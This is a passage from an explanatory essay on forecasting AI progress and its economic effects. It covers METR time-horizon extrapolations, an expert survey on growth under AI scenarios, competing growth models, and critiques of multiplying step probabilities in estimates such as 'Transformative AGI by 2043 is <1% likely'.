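| 135 days (2025) | 6.5 weeks | December 2028 | about 240 working years |
| 185 days (2024) | 4 weeks | September 2029 | about 19 working years |
| 210 days (historical) | 3 weeks | February 2030 | about 8 working years |

The dates in the third column span only about a year and a half, because the time needed to reach a given horizon is proportional to d, but the horizons in the last column differ by a factor of 250, because d is in the exponent. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for estimating when AI will reach a nearby level than for estimating what it will be able to do in 2031. By the same calculation, if pacing rules deliberately slowed progress so that each doubling took 5.4 months instead of 3.6, the horizon would reach a working year around June 2029 instead of July 2028.

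All four rows assume that the horizon keeps growing exponentially. METR preferred an exponential to an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It added that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. If the horizon will level off at five working years, or 10,000 hours, then 40 hours is 0.4 percent of the ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate at that point would be only 0.4 percent below its starting value, a slowdown too small to detect in today's data. Yet the exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would pass 10,000 hours in spring 2029 and keep rising.

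It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on doubling times from the years when models were progressing from a few minutes to 30. The latest figure is less affected, since GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes.

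The most heated dispute is over whether the horizon is a good guide to ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

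A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would follow the extrapolated path about 18 months later. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is more serious. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, but if the finding holds up, real work has its own, longer doubling time, and forecasts about office work should use it.

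### The next five years

How much confidence does a good record justify on its own? Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives one answer. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of bringing major progress, and that the forecaster starts with no idea what that chance is. After n good years and no bad ones, the probability that the next m years will all be good is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

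For the decade of steady progress that Amodei points to, this gives a probability of 11/12 (92 percent) that progress continues for one more year and 11/16 (69 percent) that it continues for five. Counting from 2019, when METR's data begin, leaves seven years of steady progress and lowers the five-year probability to 8/13 (62 percent).

These estimates are starting points for someone who knows only the past record. Popper objected that the years are not alike, and the evidence on causes supports him. One reason to go below 69 percent is that companies have to borrow more each year to keep going, but AI now speeds up the research that improves it, which is a reason to go higher. A forecaster who also expects governments to impose a slowdown should lower the estimate further if the condition requires a particular pace, but hardly at all if it requires only some improvement.

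The record is much weaker evidence that the current pace will last. Five more years at 3.6 months per doubling would mean nearly 17 doublings, four times as many as AI has made since GPT-5. Someone who gives the pace an 80 percent chance of lasting through each year, given that it has lasted until then, should give it only a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of lasting all five. That person can consistently plan for AI that handles ten-week software tasks by the end of 2027 and still expect AI to fall short of the 2,100 working years in the table.

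## Judging what follows if it does

People who agree that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, and will handle ten-week software tasks by the end of 2027, can still expect very different economies. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. The gap between the lowest and highest forecasts reaches nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

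Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how AI will develop, and some from disagreement about what effects the same AI would have. Karger and colleagues, whose scenarios and work-hours forecasts appeared in earlier sections, designed their survey to measure these two sources of disagreement separately.

### Who answered, and what they supposed

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete, and experts earned $100 an hour.

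Even so, only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less cited than those who didn't. Only two came from the group of well-known economists that included the Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which made little difference to the results. But economists who will spend a working day on questions about AI may think differently about it from those who won't, and this reweighting can't correct for that.

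Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then on the supposition that AI had reached one of three levels by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories that run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
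- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can shrink years of research to months or days, and it outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, at 38.1, 45.9 and 16.1 percent. The two groups differed much more about the effects of rapid progress.

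### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast. The growth figures for 2030 are annual averages for 2025 to 2029, and those for 2050 are averages for 2045 to 2049. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent value | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, unconditional | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
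| GDP growth, slow | | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| GDP growth, moderate | | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| GDP growth, rapid | | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation, unconditional | 63% | 61% | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| Labour-force participation, rapid | | 59% | 55% | 60% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, unconditional | 71% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, rapid | | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

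The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, but their unconditional growth forecast is barely above the recent average. That forecast is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2 percent.

Even for the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts stay within historical experience. As Karger and colleagues point out, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001. Annual labour-force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the wealth in 1939. But small differences in growth add up. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent annual growth and in 20 years at 3.5 percent. By 2050 the rapid scenario would make the American economy about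 a quarter larger than the economists otherwise expect.

The forecasts for work are more dramatic. The researchers attribute roughly 10 million of the lost jobs in the rapid scenario to AI, after subtracting the decline that economists expect in the slow scenario. This difference is not strictly an effect of AI, since the two scenarios would differ in other ways too. Yet the median economist expects unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050 after rapid progress. Most of the people who lose work in this forecast stop looking for it, so the unemployment rate would understate the job losses.

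These are medians, and respondents were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the others. If progress is rapid, the economists' typical 80 percent range for annual growth in 2045–2049 is 1 to 7 percent. The AI experts' range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent, and a quarter of those experts gave a best guess of 10 percent or more.

### Why the economists expect so little

The reason economists gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Others thought that rapid progress might itself reduce growth, through social unrest, war or people leaving work in large numbers.

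Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030. The 2030 growth forecasts are hardly a test of rapid AI's effect anyway because, like the work-hours forecasts, they cover a time before the scenario's date. The 2050 forecasts are a better test. By 2045 firms would have had about 15 years to use the rapid scenario's AI, which would presumably have improved further, yet the median economist's growth forecast for 2050 is only 0.2 percentage points higher than the one for 2030. Someone who explains low growth by a lag of two or three decades should expect faster growth towards the end of that lag.

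Part of the answer is that fewer people would be working. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect output per hour to grow 4 percent a year in 2045–2049, faster than GDP. Another part may be that the survey showed respondents graphs of past growth. Karger and colleagues concede that the graphs may have anchored respondents, so that they adjusted too little from familiar figures, but don't estimate how large the effect was. A second survey that hid the graphs from half the respondents would help to measure it.

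### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, November 2025) collected 14 published forecasts of how much AI would add to growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Tom Cunningham, an economist, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that people differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this on their respondents and reached the opposite conclusion.

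Their method splits up the *variance* of the forecasts, a measure of spread that averages the squared distance of each possible outcome from the mean. For GDP growth it works as follows:

1. Respondents gave a low, middle and high figure for growth, both unconditionally and for the rapid scenario. Fit a bell curve to each set of three figures.
2. Work out what each respondent must expect if progress is not rapid. The unconditional forecast and the probability of rapid progress together determine this.
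3. Imagine drawing a scenario at random (rapid or not), then a respondent, then a growth rate from that respondent's curve for that scenario. The total variance is the spread of all such draws.
4. Divide the total into the four parts in the table below.

| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
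| Disagreement between economists about the outcome at a given pace | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in growth forecasts would remain even if every economist held the same views. The rest comes from disagreement, nearly all of it about how a given pace of AI progress would affect growth.

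The economists disagreed noticeably about the pace. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But the published figures imply that the group as a whole expects rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, which is why the 0.3 percent is so small. An economist whose probability of rapid progress is 8 points above average expects only 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 points more growth. Disagreement about effects typically shifts an economist's forecast by about 0.6 points, over seven times as much. Variance squares these numbers, so a ratio of about 7 becomes a ratio of over 50.

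Disagreement about the pace of AI can therefore matter to a growth forecast only as much as people think the pace affects growth. An invented example in the study illustrates this:

| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both forecasters believe that rapid AI progress would transform the economy, and they disagree mainly about whether that progress will happen. In this case, disagreement about the pace of progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance, while disagreement about its effects accounts for only 3 percent.

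Cunningham's claim fits people like these. His table includes some models in which machines take over nearly all work and others that assume AI affects only a small share of it, so much of the difference between them comes from assumptions about what AI can do. The claim doesn't fit the typical economist in the survey, who expects fairly ordinary growth whichever scenario comes true.

### How far to trust the split

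Karger and colleagues caution that part of the apparent disagreement about the economy may be disagreement about AI, because the scenarios bundle mental work with robotics. They think this had little effect, because people's written explanations departed from the scenarios in a consistent way, usually assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They also caution that people could agree that progress will be rapid but disagree about how far it will go beyond the scenario's threshold.

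Another limit is that the researchers had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one, because they asked for a range of outcomes only in the unconditional and rapid cases. An economist who expects slow progress will forecast less growth than one who expects moderate progress, and the method counts the difference as a disagreement about effects. This doesn't matter much, because the economists' medians for the two scenarios are 0.6 points apart. If their odds of slow rather than moderate progress typically vary by 30 percentage points, their growth forecasts will vary by about 0.18 points, which is a little over 1 percent of the total variance. Counting that as disagreement about pace would raise the share for pace from 0.3 to about 1.5 percent, still far below the share for effects.

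A more serious problem is that the sample may not include the people in the AI industry with the most extreme views, as the researchers acknowledge. They also cut off the pooled growth forecasts at 10 percent a year so that a few very high answers would not dominate the variance. That is reasonable in a small sample, but it leaves out much of the difference between someone who expects 10 percent growth and someone who expects 30. The result is good evidence about academic economists but weaker evidence about the public argument between economists and the heads of AI companies.

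A second survey supports the finding about economists. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the main survey's figure, but expected growth of 3.0 percent by 2030 if it happened, slightly below the main survey's 3.3 percent. So one group of economists can think rapid progress is more likely than another group does without expecting more growth from it. The results don't show anyone changing their mind, since the panels contain different people and most of the main survey took place earlier.

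### The case for explosive growth

The argument for very high growth starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but can't build more workers. If the owners of machines receive a typical share of income, say, 40 percent, then doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). Each further machine adds less output than the one before, so investment alone can't keep growth high.

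If AI and robots could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and people could invest part of the extra output in still more machines. In the simplest version,

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out.

Suppose an economy invests 25 percent of its output and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20 percent. If it produces only 33 cents, growth is about 3 percent. So even if machines replace workers, growth can be explosive only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce.

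If AI can also do the work of scientists and engineers, a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Their discoveries would raise the output of each machine and make the economy larger again, so growth would speed up over time instead of settling at a high rate. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Trammell and Korinek of models with this kind of feedback.

Supporters of this argument are less certain than their models suggest. In a 2024 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They say regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want could prevent it. Erdil also led work on GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economy, in which growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035 under the default settings. Cunningham quotes him as saying he doesn't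 predict such growth over the next ten years, because his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles to the model slowed growth less than the group expected. These obstacles included difficulty in moving workers between jobs, nervous investors and too little spending on research. The paper still concludes that nobody should be highly confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it can't.

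### The case for small gains

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024, which Cunningham sets out step by step. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem: when a task becomes cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the task's share of the economy times the saving. Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of American work tasks, and another that automating them would pay within ten years in 23 percent of those cases. Together these give 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs on each such task at 27 percent, which comes to about 15 percent of the task's total cost. The gain in productivity is then

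0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071,

or 0.71 percent over ten years, about 0.07 percent a year.

Acemoglu's result depends heavily on the numbers he put into the formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of calculation with their own reading of the evidence, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. His 20 percent figure came from a 2023 study of what the language models of that time could do, and the AI of late 2026 can do far more. His estimate is therefore best read as a forecast for a world in which AI stayed close to its 2023 abilities and firms adopted it slowly. It doesn't estimate the effects of rapid progress, which would change the numbers that go into the formula.

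Economists who accept rapid progress need a different argument, and Charles Jones offers one of the most recent in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones expects AI to keep improving very quickly and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

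Bottlenecks are one way to reconcile these views. Suppose producing anything takes many kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does some of them at no cost. People then move to the work that remains. If AI does half the work, twice as many people are available for the other half, and output doubles. If AI does a share s of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work that AI does at no cost | Highest possible output | Extra growth a year, if spread over 20 years |
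|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

On these assumptions, an AI that does half of all work at no cost raises growth sharply but not explosively. The economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 is 1.5 percentage points higher after rapid AI progress than after slow progress. AI doing about a quarter of all work at no cost would raise growth by that much for 20 years. That is a cautious figure for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, though AI in that scenario may cost as much as a person.

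The table's assumptions are strict, since real firms can often replace one kind of work with another, but a similar effect occurs even when they can. As AI makes some products very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive, such as care or housing, and slow productivity growth in those sectors holds down the average. Economists call this Baumol's disease, and OECD researchers included it in their 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth.

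### The case for slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative but disagree with the heads of AI companies about what sets the pace. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than AI's abilities will. They use "technological determinism" to mean the mistake of assuming that superintelligence would remove this limit.

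Two of the three had made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. Electricity eventually transformed the economy, so calling AI "normal" in this sense allows for very large effects in the long run. Their forecast is mainly about timing. Their view is much closer to the economists' written explanations than to Acemoglu's calculation, which limits the effects of AI by limiting the tasks it can do.

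The new essay announces a research organisation, STABL, to study how fast AI spreads and what slows it down. That work is badly needed, since much of the argument so far rests on analogies with earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, the AI in the rapid scenario could plan a factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. This could remove the shortage of skilled people that slows many projects, though it would not make a court rule sooner or a power station finish early. It is unknown how much of the delay it would remove overall.

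### What each side would have to give up

The case for explosive growth depends on AI replacing people almost completely. That premise would be false if even a modest part of essential work stayed in human hands, because of the law, because customers prefer people, or because robots remain poor at it. If people still do half of all work, output can at most double, as the bottleneck table shows. The case also depends on research speeding up when AI does the thinking. If discoveries depend mainly on experiments that take months however clever the researcher is, the feedback from research to growth is weak.

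Anyone who still relies on Acemoglu's figure has to defend its assumption that AI will affect only about 5 percent of tasks within a decade. That assumption is based on more limited AI abilities than the condition "if AI progress is rapid" implies, so its defenders would have to argue that firms will leave most of the new abilities unused, which is the argument Kapoor and colleagues make.

That argument depends on AI having to work through organisations that people run. In the rapid scenario, AI can manage a business as well as a highly competent chief executive. If people could start companies that consist mostly of AI, and those companies could take customers from older firms, the slowness of the older firms would no longer limit how fast AI is adopted. Regulators and courts could still slow the new companies, but for Kapoor and colleagues' premise to hold, these outside limits would have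 to be strong enough on their own.

A reader doesn't have to choose one side, and can give each premise a probability instead. Suppose that, given rapid progress, there is a 15 percent chance that AI replaces nearly all human work and growth reaches 20 percent a year. Otherwise growth is 3.5 percent, as the median economist expects. Average expected growth is then

0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 3.5 = 6 percent,

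although the median is still 3.5 percent. Two people could therefore agree on the economists' median and disagree completely about whether explosive growth is worth preparing for. To find out, they would have to compare the probabilities they give to growth above some high threshold, such as 10 percent a year.

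## Combining the parts into an unconditional forecast

Anyone who has given each pace of AI progress a probability, and forecast growth for each pace, has implied an unconditional growth forecast without stating it. The law of total probability, applied to averages, gives the figure. For the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, annual growth up to 2030 comes to

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent.

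The economists' stated unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent, which is consistent with the sum of the parts. If the sum had been 4 percent, at least one of the seven figures would have needed rechecking.

### Using the sum as a check

The close match may owe something to luck, because the calculation mixes two kinds of figure. The probabilities are averages across the economists, while the growth rates are medians, and the law doesn't hold for medians. A group's medians can fail to add up even if every member is perfectly consistent. Take three invented forecasters who each give rapid progress a 50 percent chance:

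| | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Unconditional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Forecaster B | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Forecaster C | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Median | 6% | 3% | 3.5% |

Combining the two conditional medians gives 4.5 percent, a full point above the group's unconditional median, though nobody has made a mistake. The sum is therefore a strict test only for one person's own averages. For a group it is a rough one, and some of the survey's other figures pass it less well:

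| Median forecast | Sum of the parts | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, growth in 2030 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, growth in 2050 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Economists, work hours with generative AI in 2030 | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Economists, work hours with generative AI in 2050 | 39.5% | 40.0% |

The AI experts' forecast for 2050 is the most puzzling. Their unconditional forecast of 3.0 percent is much closer to their forecast for slow progress (2.6) than to their forecast for moderate progress (4.0), yet they thought moderate progress more likely than slow. The use of medians could explain this, as it does in the invented group. Another possible explanation is that some experts answered the unconditional question with recent growth in mind and gave the faster scenarios less weight than their own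 probabilities implied.

The sum also shows which figures matter. Suppose the economists are far too cautious about AI and the chance of rapid progress is 50 percent. Scaling the other two scenarios down in proportion gives

0.224 × 2.0 + 0.276 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 3.3 = 2.8 percent.

Making rapid progress more than three times as likely adds about a third of a percentage point to the growth forecast. Even if rapid progress were certain, the forecast would rise only to 3.3 percent, so evidence about AI's abilities alone can't bring these economists to a high growth forecast. A critic who expects 5 percent growth disagrees mainly with their estimate that growth would be 3.3 percent under rapid progress. If the critic accepts their 14 percent chance of rapid progress and their other two growth figures, that estimate would have to be about 21 percent a year. With a 50 percent chance of rapid progress,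 it would still have to be nearly 8 percent.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some economists contradicted themselves. Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to the economists' answers and found that between 11 and 21 percent of these distributions were incoherent, meaning that no forecast for futures without rapid progress could reconcile what an economist expected after rapid progress with what they expected overall.

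It is easy to give an overall forecast that contradicts your conditional ones. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and says that, if it happens, there is a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. The overall chance of growth above 7 percent must then be at least 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1). If the forecaster puts it at 1 percent, the chance of such growth without rapid progress would have to be negative, which is impossible. People may make this mistake because they picture only an ordinary future when they give their unconditional range, and remember the extraordinary ones only when a question describes them.

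In other cases, the contradiction may come from the curve-fitting. Suppose the same forecaster's unconditional median is 2.5 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth above 4 percent. These answers are consistent with the others, because that 10 percent could include a 2 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. But a bell curve fitted to them puts the chance of growth above 7 percent at less than one in 10,000. The fitted curves then contradict each other even though the forecaster's answers do not. The incoherence rate of 11 to 21 percent is therefore not a reliable count of economists who contradicted themselves, but it is a good reason to check one's own figures.

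### Ten steps to 2043

Scenarios divide the future into alternatives, so their contributions add up. Many arguments about AI instead list events that must all happen, so the probabilities multiply. The best-known example is an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. The contest's judges put it between about 10 and 45 percent.

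The contest required AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems would cost $25 an hour or less, including any robot bodies, and would already be in use on a large scale. An AI as clever as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count. They then estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and did the same for 2100.

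| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 95% |
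| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1 percent, and the five derailments reduce that to 0.4 percent. The cost of running AI lowers the forecast most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve no more than about 100-fold within 15 years. AI that needs far less computation than a brain would have to close much of the remaining gap.

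"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" invites readers to substitute their own probabilities and warns that even a 10 percent forecast is hard to reach. If every software step is certain to succeed and nothing derails progress, the forecast is still only 4.4 percent. Doubling all the technical probabilities (up to a maximum of 100 percent) and ruling out derailment by regulation or AI-caused delay raises it to about 14 percent.

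### Objections to the ten steps

Ten uncertain steps will nearly always multiply to something small, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders address the suspicion this raises under the heading "Is our framework a trick?" They say such a calculation can mislead by ignoring other routes to the outcome or by using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong, and they deny doing either. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that their probabilities differ from the ones they would give unconditionally. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect chip factories to be built far faster than today, and war and regulation to be more likely. They also point to the 41 percent for 2100 as proof that the method can give a high number.

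That last reply answers only the simplest version of the objection. Multiplying the probabilities gives a high number if every step is likely, and the step probabilities for the year 2100 average about 90 percent. This doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are right.

Readers of the paper questioned more strongly whether the steps are separate requirements. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and cleverer AI can get useful work out of clumsier robots. Suppose success depends on five independent scores, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The chance of success is one in two if only their total has to beat its average, but one in 32 if every score has to beat its own average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow for some trade-offs, since their 16 percent estimate combines a wide range of possible software needs with a range of hardware costs. But if that step already covers how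 efficient the algorithms turn out to be, it is less clear what uncertainty the separate 60 and 40 percent estimates are meant to cover.

The list of derailments includes war only as a cause of delay, though a government at war might also invest heavily in AI. The figure for depressions also looks barely conditional. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which implies a 10 percent chance in 20 years. They then use the same 10 percent for a world on track to transformative AGI, and assume that half of such depressions would cause a fatal delay. But a world in which machines are about to do nearly all work is unlikely to have depressions at exactly the historical rate, and might have fewer or worse ones.

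They also note that derailments matter less if AGI comes early, and advise anyone who expects it within 5 or 10 years to substantially lower their estimates of those risks. This concession is bigger than it looks, because if all five technical steps succeed by 2043, progress is more likely to have been fast, in which case a war in 2041 would come too late to matter.

Readers who accept the list but think some steps are linked can follow the paper's advice to keep the least likely step in each linked group and set the rest to 100 percent. Treating algorithms, learning and running costs as one group, and robots and chip factories as another, raises the total from 0.4 to 2.8 percent. Raising the probability for running costs from 16 to 50 percent then gives 9 percent. Also cutting the combined risk of derailment from 62 to 20 percent gives 18 percent, which is inside the judges' range. So the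 dispute is over a few judgements, above all about computation, although the list of ten steps makes it look broader.

Some of the evidence has also changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited Waymo, which had not matched human drivers after 14 years, to show how slowly AI learns when practice is expensive, but Waymo now reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. They also doubted that AI would greatly speed up its own development before it became transformative. METR's estimate that AI has caused most of a recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress is evidence against this view, though we can infer little from it about robots or chip factories.

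### Why long chains come out low

How much a chain's total depends on small changes in its steps is easy to underestimate:

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Few people can tell an 80 percent chance from a 95 percent chance for something as unfamiliar as the world supply of robots. When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, using 95 percent instead of 80 percent for each step raises the result from 11 to 60 percent.

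The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. The stages, listed in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, ran from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

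Yudkowsky blames three habits. People give a later stage the probability it has today instead of supposing that every earlier stage has succeeded. They forget that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. They also prefer middling probabilities, so an author can make the combined probability as low as they like by adding stages. He thinks the first habit is hard to break even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

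An invented candidate shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the candidate has deep support and will pass each stage with a probability of 90 percent. Otherwise the support is shallow, and the probability is 45 percent a stage. The chance of passing the first stage is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 50 percent. Multiplying that by itself six times gives 1.5 percent. But the true chance of passing all six is

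0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.061,

or about 6 percent, four times as high. Each success is evidence of deep support, so the later stages become more likely to go well. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 59 percent rather than 25. A single hidden cause, such as an unexpectedly powerful way of training AI, could link the steps to AGI in the same way.

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to reason like this. It is a theorem that the probability of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities, and he doesn't dispute it. Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. His own estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) had been called an "egregious" example of the fallacy, but he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw only one serious route to success.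 He grants that it is very hard to imagine fully that several surprising steps have succeeded. But he says two bad examples are too few to condemn a method, and he points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, which works much better than guessing the total. That comparison is limited because businesses can measure their rates, while nobody can measure how often civilisations scale up robot production.

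### Why detailed stories feel likely

Listing the steps to an outcome can make it seem too unlikely, but telling them as a story can make it seem too likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*, because P(A and B) can never exceed P(B).

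Critics have suggested that the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the result of another of the experiments, in which no participant saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone.

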